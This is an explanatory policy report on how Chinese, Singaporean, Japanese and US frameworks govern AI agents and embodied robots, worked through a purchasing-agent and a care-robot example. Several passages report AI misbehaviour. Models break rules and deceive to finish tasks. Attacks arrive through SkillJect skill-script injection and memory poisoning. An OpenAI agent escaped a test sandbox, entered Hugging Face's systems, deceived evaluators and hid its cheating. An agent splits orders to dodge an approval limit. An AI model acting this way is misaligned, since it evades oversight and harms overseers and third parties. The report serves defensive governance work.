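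Agents may also break rules to finish a job. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises an experiment by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, in which ten leading models faced tasks that they could complete only through malicious action. Eight of the ten had misalignment rates above 65%. Stronger reasoning didn't lower the rate, but it shifted the behaviour from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with a justification. Because the experiment used only tasks of this kind, its results are weak evidence of how agents handle routine ones, such as ordering paper. They do suggest that a company should not rely on written instructions alone.

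The third heading, calls and execution, covers hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated replies from tools and overloaded resources. For example, a supplier could hide text in its product page telling the agent to choose its goods. In tests of one such attack method, SkillJect, which Concordia AI also summarised, researchers hid malicious code in the helper scripts of "skills", the add-on packages that coding agents use. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a crude injection of instructions.

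Memory risks include poor retention, distortion, contamination and theft. The mailbox agent lost an instruction, but a false memory can be just as harmful. If an attacker's message persuades the purchasing agent to store a new bank account for a regular supplier, every later payment will go to that account, even after someone deletes the message.

One attack can combine all four risks. A web page containing malicious instructions reaches the agent through a tool, changes its plan, plants false bank details in its memory and uses its broad permissions to move money. The company can stop the loss at any of these points. Limiting permissions is usually the easiest way, because a spending cap works even when nobody has detected the attack.

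### The agent appendix

TC260 develops its approach in Appendix 2, the "agentic AI risk management framework", which Chinese press accounts outline. According to 虎嗅网's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), version 3.0 covers eight stages of an agent's life, from design to retirement. The list of application risks has only four headings for agents, so the eight stages presumably come from the appendix. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) reports three of the measures: mandatory human approval for key decisions, a unique identity with matching credentials for each agent, and permissions that depend on the task.

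The purchasing agent shows what a company might do at each stage. The precautions below are illustrations, not TC260's wording.

1. **Design.** The company decides which purchases need a manager's approval, such as any order from a new supplier.
2. **Deployment.** It gives the agent its own account and card instead of an employee's login, so that the records show who bought what.
3. **Instruction input.** The software separates requests from staff from text that the agent finds in emails and on web pages.
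4. **Planning.** A check compares the agent's plan with the original request before the agent spends anything.
5. **Tool calls.** The agent receives permission to pay for one order, and the permission expires afterwards.
6. **Memory.** Suppliers' bank details sit in a database that the agent can read but not change.
7. **Output.** Someone compares the agent's report of a purchase with the invoice and the delivery.
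8. **Retirement.** The company cancels the card, revokes the credentials and deletes or archives the memory.

Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University of China, told 青州广电 that agent identity helps to prevent risks in advance and, after an accident, to trace which agents took part in a task.

Mandatory approval is harder to get right. A manager who approves 400 orders a month by hand makes about 20 decisions every working day and will probably soon stop reading the orders. 虎嗅网 warns that constant requests for permission train people to click "allow". It recommends reserving human intervention for actions with serious consequences and keeping the power to interrupt an agent and reverse its work. A company therefore has to decide carefully what counts as a key decision, and the answer will differ between a stationery order and a hospital's drug order.

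### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

Four months before version 3.0, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, issued a policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions. The document defines an agent by its ability to autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute. Officials wanted to promote agents as well as control them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 scenarios for their use, from scientific research to social governance. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presented the document as a way to carry out the national "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar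 applications by 2027.

The Opinions sort an agent's decisions into three tiers of authority, which AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, labels user-only, user-authorised and autonomous. For the purchasing agent, signing a credit agreement might belong to the user alone, buying from a new supplier might need authorisation, and reordering paper might be autonomous. Even for autonomous decisions, users should keep final authority, according to The Straits Times, and 虎嗅网 adds that an agent must not act beyond what its user has authorised.

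Reports differ on whether the Opinions bind companies. AlgeriaTech describes mandatory filing, testing before deployment and recall for agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

The Opinions seem to be a policy programme that directs the work of government bodies and binds companies only through later rules, although existing laws apply to agents in the meantime. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the passage on detecting and blocking improper behaviour is part of a plan to develop better tools and assigns no duty to a particular company. The Opinions also support writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but this plan is not itself binding. Xinhua's official English summary mentions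 neither a starting date nor penalties.

The enforcement date of 15 July 2026 that some summaries give for the Opinions probably belongs to the CAC's regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI reports that this regulation was issued on 10 April and took effect on 15 July. It covers services that provide continuous emotional interaction and exempts productivity assistants, so it would not normally apply to a purchasing agent.

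In the Opinions, the ministries also propose research on shared infrastructure, including platforms for registering agents, digital identities and declarations of what each agent can do. Geopolitechs interprets this as a plan for a future internet on which AI systems deal directly with one another. 虎嗅网 reports that CNNIC, which manages China's internet domain names, launched one part of this in September 2026, a service that verifies agents' identities. A supplier could use such a service to confirm which agent had placed an order, but would still need to know whether the agent had permission to spend the money.

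### Proposed standards and product levels

TC260 did some of the preparatory work in a 90-page report on agent security earlier in 2026. According to Concordia AI, the report maps 11 threats across four abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and proposes a remedy for each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

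The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. The first of the six is a basic security framework, and the others cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents and the classification of applications. This timetable is slow for products that spread as fast as OpenClaw did.

Industry groups have started on narrower standards. At a conference in September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China began work on two, one for agents' identity and authorisation and another for their security while running. Both are group standards, which an association issues and companies may choose to adopt. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, is helping to write them and launched its own service for verifying commercial agents at the same conference. Ant knows a great deal about payment fraud, but it would also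 benefit if the standards resembled its product.

A guide dated 10 June 2026 grades the security of assistant agents from L1 to L5. Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, published it with CAICT and other bodies, and no regulator issued it.

| Level | What the product can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Meet basic compliance and security requirements |
| L2 | Keep audit records and resist common risks |
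| L3 | Protect itself throughout its lifecycle against more serious attacks |
| L4 | Stay secure when working with other agents, devices and organisations |
| L5 | Resist advanced, persistent attacks with several layers of defence |

The scale is easy to misread because higher levels mean more protection, while higher grades on TC260's five-level scale mean more risk. The Chinese names add to the confusion, since L3 is called "autonomous" and L5 "self-governing" even though neither level measures how freely an agent acts. A buyer could use both scales together, for example by requiring at least L4 protection for an agent whose use TC260 would grade as a major risk.

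The guide's checks range from user input to cooperation with other agents. For financial services, it calls for full tracing of transactions and human review of every operation involving funds. Assessors can inspect documents and settings or try to break into the product, which is more demanding than a self-declaration. The guide also recommends building in an authoritative body of knowledge, which Xinhua supplies. A buyer can take the security tests seriously without accepting that recommendation.

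### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has addressed its guidance on agents more directly to the organisations that deploy them. In the first edition of its framework, from January 2026, it asked them to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help end users use it responsibly. IMDA's later section on systemic and multi-agent risks is relevant when one agent treats another's mistake as an instruction. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a catalogue entry from an AI testing company, lists 18 risks and 94 controls in version 1.5.

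The advice to assess and limit risks in advance could lead a company to decide against using an agent. For example, if staff always order the same supplies from the same two shops, a standing order would be enough, and it would avoid the risk of someone hijacking an agent by sending it a message.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has published a more technical scheme, the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. It is separate from the TrustX scheme, which has the same initials, ARC. GovTech distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a particular capability, and links each risk to technical controls. An agent that only reads calendars would need the baseline controls. If a company later let the agent make payments, the company would add the controls for that capability without repeating the whole assessment.

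This makes the scheme practical for an organisation with hundreds of agents. A company should still look at combinations of capabilities. The risks of reading public web pages and making payments may each be manageable alone, but if one agent does both, a stranger's web page can trigger a payment.

The United States has no equivalent framework. A Congressional Research Service report updated on 6 July 2026 found no known federal guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to the trade publication Forkast. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. Until this work produces guidance, an American company has to apply the general NIST AI RMF. GovTech's *Introducing the ARC Framework* argues that NIST's playbook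 sets useful principles but lacks a specific focus on agents and the technical measures to manage them.

### A purchasing agent with a company card

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for ten office chairs by Friday. The usual supplier charges 900 yuan each, or 9,000 yuan in total. The agent finds an unfamiliar website that lists the chairs for 600 yuan each, payable in advance by bank transfer, but the site is fraudulent.

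虎嗅网 describes a form of authorisation that software can enforce. The company replaces a general instruction, such as "buy furniture", with a record of the person the agent acts for, the task, the budget, the expiry date and whether the agent may pass the job to another agent. For a purchase of chairs, the record could set a limit of 9,000 yuan, restrict the agent to approved suppliers and expire on Friday. A gateway outside the model compares each request with the record. If the agent tries to pay a supplier that is not on the list, the gateway blocks the payment and refers the decision to a manager.

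Chinese and Singaporean texts would lead a careful company to much the same arrangement:

| Step | Chinese texts | Singaporean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Grade the risk and choose the key decisions | Decide whether an agent suits the task, then limit its tools and data |
| Account and card | A unique identity, with permissions for the task | Baseline controls, plus controls for making payments |
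| New supplier | Human approval at a key decision | Human approval at a checkpoint the company has defined |
| Everyday use | The user keeps final authority | Staff learn what the agent can do and how to oversee it |

If the company requires approval only for payments above 5,000 yuan, the agent can buy the chairs in two orders of 4,500 yuan without asking. It may do this with no intent to defraud, simply because splitting the order is the quickest way to meet the deadline. The limit should apply to the whole task, and the company should also cap the card's monthly total.

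Delegation creates a similar gap. If the purchasing agent passes work to a separate payment agent, the payment agent should receive no more authority than the purchasing agent has. Otherwise the company could limit the purchasing agent to 9,000 yuan while the payment agent spends 20,000.

A manager's approval also doesn't oblige a supplier's website to accept an agent. A Chinese court has signalled that an agent may need both its user's consent and the platform's authorisation, according to The Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese business. Platforms have good reasons to refuse unknown agents, but 虎嗅网 notes that they could also use security as an excuse to admit only their own. The precautions don't settle who bears the loss if the manager approves the fraudulent supplier by mistake.

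### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left a restricted environment during a cybersecurity exercise and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, a United Nations scientific panel reviewed the event in its first thematic brief. According to 青州广电, the panel found that the agent had also deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating, and that no human had ordered any of these steps.

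The incident came two months before Version 3.0, but it is still a useful test of that version's advice. The developer's tasks of securing the test environment and evaluating the model would have applied, as would the agent measures on permissions and identity. The cybersecurity part of TC260's list includes the central danger, which is that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal crosses a boundary and carries out an attack on its own initiative.

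Human approval alone would have done little, because an approval step restrains an agent only if every action has to pass through it, and this agent found a way around it. A test environment therefore needs controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a network with no outside connection.

A unique identity has a similar limitation, because an intruding agent is unlikely to identify itself to the victim. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told 青州广电 that Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. The identity would be more useful to the developer, who could use its logs to find out which agent had left and whom to warn.

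Warning victims quickly matters because the next one may be a public service. In June another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until 10 September. TC260's emergency guideline asks companies to report incidents to regulators, but a report to a Chinese regulator would not necessarily reach a victim abroad.

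Singapore's agent framework fits the July event less closely because it is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and the agent in that event was still in an exercise. The framework's advice to limit access in advance would apply equally to a laboratory.

Zeng believes strong enough guardrails and outside supervision would prevent most such escapes. He wants neutral bodies to look for problems that companies miss, since the companies do not fully know the newest risks. But an agent that recognises a test could deceive outside testers too, so they would need to inspect the environment as well as the agent.

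### One grade or four dimensions

The purchasing agent and the agent that entered Hugging Face's systems differ in more than the seriousness of what they could do. In *Nature* in August 2026 a Google DeepMind team argued that a single overall risk level hides such differences. 学术头条's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026) explains the team's alternative, a profile with four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far an agent can act without human direction, on a scale from 0 to 5;
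- efficacy, or how strongly it can affect its environment, with separate categories for simulated, digitally mediated and physical settings;
- goal complexity, from no goals to goals that the agent can generate for itself;
- generality, from no area of use to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The team compared four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. A Waymo self-driving car has less generality than Claude but affects the physical world directly. A single scale from "less agentic" to "more agentic" could not sensibly rank all four.

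The profile is most useful for choosing precautions. A highly autonomous agent needs action logs and a way to stop it, because a person may not be able to react in time. An agent with complex goals needs its individual actions traced, because it can reach a correct result by a forbidden method. A general agent may need oversight from several regulators, while a narrow one can usually follow the rules of a single sector.

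TC260's grading loses some of this detail because its intelligence dimension combines autonomy with the ability to plan and perform many kinds of task. A purchasing agent used by a few companies and a homework chatbot used by millions might both be graded "considerable", although the agent needs a spending cap and the chatbot needs checks on its answers. The measures for agents in version 3.0 partly correct for this by attaching precautions to identity, permissions and key decisions. The objection applies less well to the NIST AI RMF, which the team also criticises, because it assigns no overall level and asks organisations to assess several qualities separately.

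The profile leaves out scale, so an agent gets the same profile whether there is one copy of it or a million. The team has not yet supplied measurements for the levels, and it leaves open who should set them and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and platforms. Without those measurements, two assessors could give the purchasing agent different profiles and have no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

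A regulator with 10,000 products to oversee also needs to decide which to inspect first. A single grade is adequate for that, while four separate scores don't put the products in order. The company that runs the agent should use the fuller profile to choose its controls, and update that profile whenever the agent gets a new tool. The DeepMind team's comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 with Claude shows why the updates are needed, since access to tools accounted for much of the difference between a system that answers questions and one that acts.

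## How the frameworks were extended to robots and other embodied AI

A robot that runs on a language model has the weaknesses of other AI agents, and its body can hit, crush or drop someone. TC260 lists four risks of embodied AI in version 3.0 of its framework. The main example in this section is a care robot in a private home that fetches things for an older woman, helps her out of her chair and talks to her in the evenings.

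### The four risks

The first entry covers perception of the environment. Robots rely on cameras, microphones and force sensors, which attackers can jam or spoof. TC260 notes that ordinary conditions, such as blocked views and sudden changes of light, can also cause errors. In low sun through the window, the care robot may fail to distinguish the woman's hand from a pale armrest.

The second is physical execution, where the robot makes a harmful movement because of a model's hallucination, a recognition error, a flawed control algorithm or a broken part. For example, the care robot might start lifting the woman before she has both feet on the floor.

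The third entry, on human contact, is the broadest. It includes breaches of bodily boundaries, emotional dependence and manipulation, and human-like design that leads people to mistake what they are dealing with. The woman might believe that the robot misses her when she is out, and stop visiting her daughter. TC260 also lists unclear responsibility and missing ethical rules here, although these are failings of institutions rather than the machine.

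The last entry concerns groups of machines in places such as warehouses, production lines and connected roads, and barely applies to a single robot at home. If 50 warehouse robots share a map and one wrongly reports that an aisle is clear, the others may drive into the obstruction. TC260 also warns of malicious machines joining a group, faults that spread from one machine to another, and behaviour that emerges when many machines interact.

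Some of these dangers have already injured people. Japan's AI Safety Institute collected examples in its robot safety guide, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026). In South Korea in 2023, an industrial robot mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death. A humanoid robot in China suddenly swung its arms and injured a worker. A delivery robot and a pedestrian collided on a pavement. The institute suggests the pedestrian may have unconsciously expected the robot to move aside.

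### How an error becomes an injury

The Japanese institute divides a robot's work into recognition, planning and control. An error can pass through all three stages without any part breaking:

1. **Recognition.** The woman's hand is resting on the armrest. Because of the glare, the vision model labels it as part of the chair.
2. **Planning.** The robot has to steady the chair before she stands, so it chooses to grip what it takes for an empty armrest.
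3. **Control.** The gripper closes at the chosen point with the requested force and breaks her fingers.

A technician who tested the motors afterwards would find nothing wrong. The last chance to prevent the injury was at the third stage, where a force sensor might have detected that the gripper was closing on something softer than wood.

Planning can also introduce errors. Liu Dian and other experts, whose views Legal Daily's website collected in *筑牢具身智能安全发展法治根基* (2026), warn that decision algorithms can settle on a local optimum in changing surroundings. A local optimum is a plan that is better than slight variations of it but not the best available. The care robot might keep adjusting its grip when it should let go and ask the woman to move her hand.

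Newer designs make the stages harder to separate. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken instruction directly into movement. In a robot with separate modules, an engineer can check whether the vision system located the hand before the planner uses the result, but a single model may have no intermediate result to check.

### Precautions and their limits

TC260 puts the countermeasures for embodied AI in section 3.2 of version 3.0. The section takes up about three pages in Chinese and also covers agents, cybersecurity and all the other application risks. Unlike agents, embodied AI has no appendix of its own. A manufacturer will therefore need engineering standards for the actual limits and tests.

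Four precautions are common in robotics, and the care robot shows what each can do. The figures are invented.

**Limits on motion.** A speed limit on a robot's arm works even if the model has misinterpreted the whole scene. If the robot takes 0.4 seconds to detect an obstacle and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 20 centimetres before braking and another 5 while braking. At 0.1 metres per second, the total is about 4 centimetres, and the arm carries one twenty-fifth of the energy.

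The emergency stop should run on the robot itself. If a cloud service delayed the command by half a second, the faster arm would move another 25 centimetres. The stop also shouldn't cut the power while the robot is holding someone up, because the robot could drop her. For remotely operated delivery robots, the Japanese institute asks for either a safe stop or an autonomous retreat from danger. A care robot needs a similar choice between holding still and lowering the woman gently.

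MLex (2026) reports that Grab, a Southeast Asian transport company, tests its delivery robots in simulation and then with a few machines before it deploys hundreds. Its chief technology officer still expects "a long tail of issues". Trials can miss rare failures. If a care robot completes 3,000 independent test lifts without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 lifts, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand robots each making ten lifts a day would injure ten people daily on average.

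TC260 lists a lack of evidence for assigning responsibility as one of the harms of human contact with robots. According to the law firm Han Kun's *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (2026), investigators need to reconstruct the model's judgement, its calls to other systems and the machine's movements. From the motor log alone, an investigator would learn that the gripper followed its instructions but not why it received them.

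These precautions do much less about emotional dependence. A speed limit will not stop the woman from withdrawing from her family, and no single movement marks when the harm occurs. The Japanese institute notes that psychological harm is hard to detect and measure, and that how severe it is depends on the person and how often they use the robot.

### The rules that already bind a care robot

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer builds the robot around another company's model, and a home-care agency rents it to the woman. Several existing rules may apply alongside version 3.0:

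| Rule in China | When it applies to the robot | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality and liability law | Whenever a defect causes harm | The manufacturer and the seller |
| Mandatory GB standards, such as those for household appliances | If a standard covers the product | The manufacturer |
| Medical device rules | If its intended purpose includes diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease | The company that registers the device, usually the manufacturer |
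| Personal Information Protection Law | If it records the woman or her visitors | Whoever decides how to use the recordings |
| The CAC's regulation on AI companions | Probably, if it offers continuous emotional interaction | The provider of the service |
| Vehicle approval | Not to an indoor robot, but to a car that uses the same model | The vehicle manufacturer |
| Version 3.0 | In every case, as advice | Nobody |

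International robot standards are also voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires them. The most relevant is ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for service robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it would matter more to the factory that builds the care robot, if that factory uses robot arms.

Whether the medical row applies depends on the robot's purpose, so a software update could change the robot's legal position without changing any of its parts. A robot that fetches slippers is not a medical device. If the manufacturer adds a function that monitors the woman's heart disease, it may have to register the robot before selling the updated robot. Following Version 3.0, however carefully, would not replace that registration.

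In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves car models before manufacturers can sell them, while in the United States manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. Neither procedure tests whether an AI model that drives well can also do other physical tasks, such as helping someone out of a chair.

The regulation on AI companions sets binding rules on some of TC260's least tangible concerns. The Japanese institute considered the December 2025 draft relevant to robots, and lists emotional manipulation, dependence and the protection of older people among the draft's subjects. The provider of the evening conversations may therefore have legal duties even if the robot never touches the woman.

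The model company's duties are harder to determine, because most of these rules apply to whoever makes the finished product or runs the service. Han Kun suggests that the parties work out who has control by asking who chooses the model, who sets the robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the evidence. The firm also distinguishes the customer from the user. Here the agency is the customer and the woman is the user, so the agency should not leave her to check the robot's settings.

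Even so, the contracts may not settle who pays for an injury. The experts in Legal Daily say that responsibility is difficult to divide among developer, deployer and user after an accident, and that specific rules for physical interaction are still being developed. Chinese courts already apply stricter liability to physical AI, but they rule only after someone has been hurt.

A company that exports the robot to the European Union will face new legal requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026). The regulation requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured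 person could also claim against the company that supplied a defective model.

### China's standards for humanoids and embodied AI

Chinese officials have economic reasons to write standards quickly, since the current five-year plan treats embodied AI as a new source of growth. In late 2025 the MIIT set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that China has also released national standards for several stages of a humanoid's lifecycle. Only those with the GB prefix are mandatory.

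On the security side, TC260's secretariat published a research report on industrial embodied AI, *工业具身智能安全标准化研究*, in March 2026, six months before version 3.0. The drafters came from a state electronics standards institute, a cybersecurity certification centre, a university and a laboratory. The report is meant to prepare for national standards and creates no duties. It is of limited help to the care robot's manufacturer, because a factory can fence off a machine and train everyone who works near it, while a home may have untrained visitors and pets.

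More than 20 academics and industry specialists had already discussed a wider approach at a meeting described in the China Computer Federation's *具身智能安全：内涵及治理* (2025). They treated hardware, software, algorithms and data as possible targets of attack. A standard that covered only one of these would miss attacks through the others. For example, an attacker could take over a care robot through its software and use its working motors to hurt the person in its care.

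Tests of a robot's judgement have also begun to appear. *聚焦应用安全！具身智能评测体系发布* (2026), a November report by the state broadcaster, describes a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities. An AI model writes dangerous tasks, and the robot's model reasons about each one and generates a video of what it would do. AI and human assessors then score the result. In one task, two robots were told to lay a lamp's power cable across a lit candle. One stayed still, while the other laid the cable precisely on the flame and scored zero.

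The test set has more than 20,000 cases, which makes it useful for finding models that obey dangerous instructions. But generated videos cannot show a worn brake or a loose cable, so a manufacturer still has to test the physical machine.

### Japan, Singapore and the gaps elsewhere

Japan has the most detailed guidance among the countries compared here. The AI Safety Institute's guide, dated 23 July 2026, is for companies that develop or provide robots. It uses the roles from the AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The institute sorts harm into physical, psychological and social risks, and traces each to four possible causes: the AI, the robot, people and society. For example, a worker who walks into a robot's path is a human cause of physical risk, and a lack of rules for robots on pavements is a social cause.

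This grid handles mixed causes better than TC260's four entries. If the care robot breaks the woman's fingers, its manufacturer can record a physical harm caused by AI and check separately whether poor training of the agency's staff contributed. TC260's list handles groups of machines better because it gives them their own entry.

The institute based its advice on trials of robots that serve in restaurants and remotely operated delivery robots. It proposes nine criteria, including physical safety, stability, human intervention, privacy and suitable interaction with people. Companies can assess these criteria through risk analysis, simulation, trials and analysis after incidents. The institute warns companies not to choose safety measures by expected cost alone, because a wrong estimate could hide a serious danger.

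The institute leaves vision-language-action models and other robot foundation models to later editions of the guide. This is a large gap, because the errors of these systems are the hardest to trace. The institute intends its risk categories to apply to them too, but a company cannot work out from the categories how to test such a model.

Singapore is at an earlier stage. Its white paper with the standards body ASTM International, published in June 2026, grew partly out of a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. Singapore and ASTM identify five gaps in standards: data governance, the reliability of AI in company systems, workplace safety, connections between machines, and certification for buyers. They argue that poor data handling can cause accidents, since incomplete data affects how a robot interprets its surroundings. They invite others to help develop tests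 and standards, but the paper itself contains none that a manufacturer could use to certify a robot.

The other frameworks have no separate rules for robots. The NIST AI RMF applies to robots only in general terms, although NIST has also developed widely used test methods for them. Canada's code covers generative systems, so it could apply to the care robot's language model, but it sets no limits for the robot's arms. Australia's six practices are general management advice.

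### A separate class or product safety law

There is a strong case that product safety law already covers robots. If the care robot crushes a hand, the injury is the same whether a gear or a neural network failed. Authorities can order recalls and courts can award compensation, while TC260 can only advise. The South Korean accident involved an industrial robot, which engineers have long known how to fence off. The EU's Machinery Regulation also suggests that lawmakers can extend old rules to new technology, since it addresses both machine learning and the psychological stress of working with machines.

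On the other side, the law scholars 李 and 陈 (2025) argue that earlier industrial robots repeated preset movements, so standards could control the danger by limiting those movements. Embodied AI makes its own decisions, they argue, so the danger also depends on its data and algorithms. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson likewise call for a dedicated interdisciplinary effort, and cite a survey that finds physical AI poses risks that AI without a body does not. The candle test is the best evidence for this view, because the robot that failed moved accurately and no limit on speed or force would have stopped it.

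Much of the disagreement is about whether a conventional safety system can recognise the danger. The Japanese institute describes machinery principles under which engineers keep safety functions independent of the rest of the machine. Another standard, IEC 61508, grades how reliable those functions must be. Its second-lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation. A vision model that checks for a hand ten times a second and misses one in 10,000 would make between three and four errors an hour. It is much safer to protect the hand with a simple force limit that applies regardless of the model's output.

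Limiting a robot's force does not help it recognise a fire hazard, however. The institute treats AI that takes over a human role, such as a self-driving car, as a separate case. Conventional engineering can ensure that the brakes respond to a command, but someone still has to judge whether the AI brakes at the right time. An international committee is drafting a standard on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which may narrow this gap.

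A separate class therefore seems justified for judgement, emotional influence and the coordination of groups. Limits on speed, force and stopping should stay in product safety law, which can already enforce them. TC260's heading covers both kinds of risk, listing broken hardware beside hallucinating models. A regulator who made the heading binding would need to separate them to avoid duplicating product safety rules.

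## How China's voluntary texts become binding rules

China's voluntary texts become binding in at least five ways. Of the examples below, only the labelling rules have become detailed duties that a regulator can enforce directly.

| Route | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 plans a standard | Grading of AI applications | A draft recommended standard |
| Regulators use a standard in official filing | Security tests for chatbots | A recommended standard that providers can hardly avoid |
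| Binding measures follow a guideline | Labels on AI-generated content | Binding since September 2025 |
| Lawmakers add a clause to an existing law | The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force, with no duties for companies |
| Courts or inspectors use a text as a yardstick | Deciding whether an AI provider was careless | Possible, case by case |

### Planned standards

In January 2025 TC260 published its AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which sets out the existing and future standards needed to carry out version 1.0 of its framework. The plan is not binding, but it shows companies which subjects TC260 intends to cover.

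TC260 created a separate working group for AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Its earlier group had also handled subjects such as quantum computing. According to AI Safety in China, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation. Two weeks later TC260 published its priorities for the year:

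- classification and grading of AI applications;
- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human interaction;
- agents;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

At that point, version 2.0 of the framework was more than six months old, but TC260 had not yet revised the Standards System to match it. Standards take longer to write than the framework, so a company may receive a finished standard based on an edition that TC260 has already replaced.

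Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. Progress on risk grading gives that forecast limited support. TC260 first proposed grading in September 2024, and 22 months later it had only a draft of a voluntary standard.

### Standards used in filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under them, providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms if the services they offer the public could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures did not explain how to carry out the assessment.

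TC260 published the assessment method as a draft in October 2023 and as a technical document in February 2024. In the technical document, TC260 told providers to assess their services and submit the report when they filed. It also told any provider building on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. A start-up that wanted to offer a public chatbot therefore had a strong reason to run TC260's tests, even though no law mentioned them. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

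TC260 published a draft of the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in May 2024. The standard took effect in November 2025 and gave the text a higher rank, but its practical force still came from the filing process, which had already used the technical document for well over a year.

The dates also rule out version 1.0 of the Chinese Framework as the source, because TC260 issued the technical document about six months earlier. In version 1.0, TC260 advised developers in general terms to test their models regularly, which chatbot providers already had to do in order to file.

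Some of the document's content never became part of the tests. TC260 warned providers about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks that the test questions cover, so a provider could pass every test without checking for them.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling went further, from a practice guideline to a binding rule within about two years:

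1. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", the CAC's term for generated or altered media, took effect. Providers had to add conspicuous labels to content that might mislead the public.
2. In August 2023, TC260 published a practice guideline on how to do it, with visible text and hidden watermarks.
3. On 9 September 2024, TC260 called in version 1.0 for rules on explicit and implicit labels, from the creation of content to its distribution.
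4. On 14 September 2024, the CAC published draft measures with the same two kinds of label, alongside a draft mandatory standard.
5. In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued the final measures. The measures and the standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025.

Labeling was already mandatory when TC260 wrote its guideline. A later standard made the method of labeling mandatory too, but changed it. In the 2023 guideline, TC260 asked for label text that covered at least 0.3% of an image or was at least 20 pixels high. Under the mandatory standard, the text must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. For an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, this raises the minimum height from 20 pixels to 54.

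The measures also cover more companies than the 2023 guideline, which TC260 wrote for providers of generative AI. They add duties for platforms, which must check a file's metadata for the hidden label and warn readers about content that appears to be AI-generated, and they give app stores a checking role.

The draft mandatory labelling standard was public four months before TC260 released its Standards System plan, so the plan did not start that work, though it may have helped to organise it. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless cite the labelling standards as early results of the Standards System.

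### Clauses in existing laws

In October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its first paragraph, the state supports AI research and the building of computing and data resources. The state also improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promotes the use of AI. Under the second paragraph, the state supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

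The state is responsible for all of these tasks. Article 20 does not require developers to test models, grade risks, file records or report incidents, and it sets no penalties for companies. A developer could ignore all of version 3.0 without breaching Article 20. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for later rules, which may be its main use.

每经网's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) reports that lawmakers began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. Under an inserted clause, the authorities would deal with the manufacturer or importer if a self-driving car broke a traffic rule while driving itself. A car that only assists its driver would count as an ordinary car. A mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

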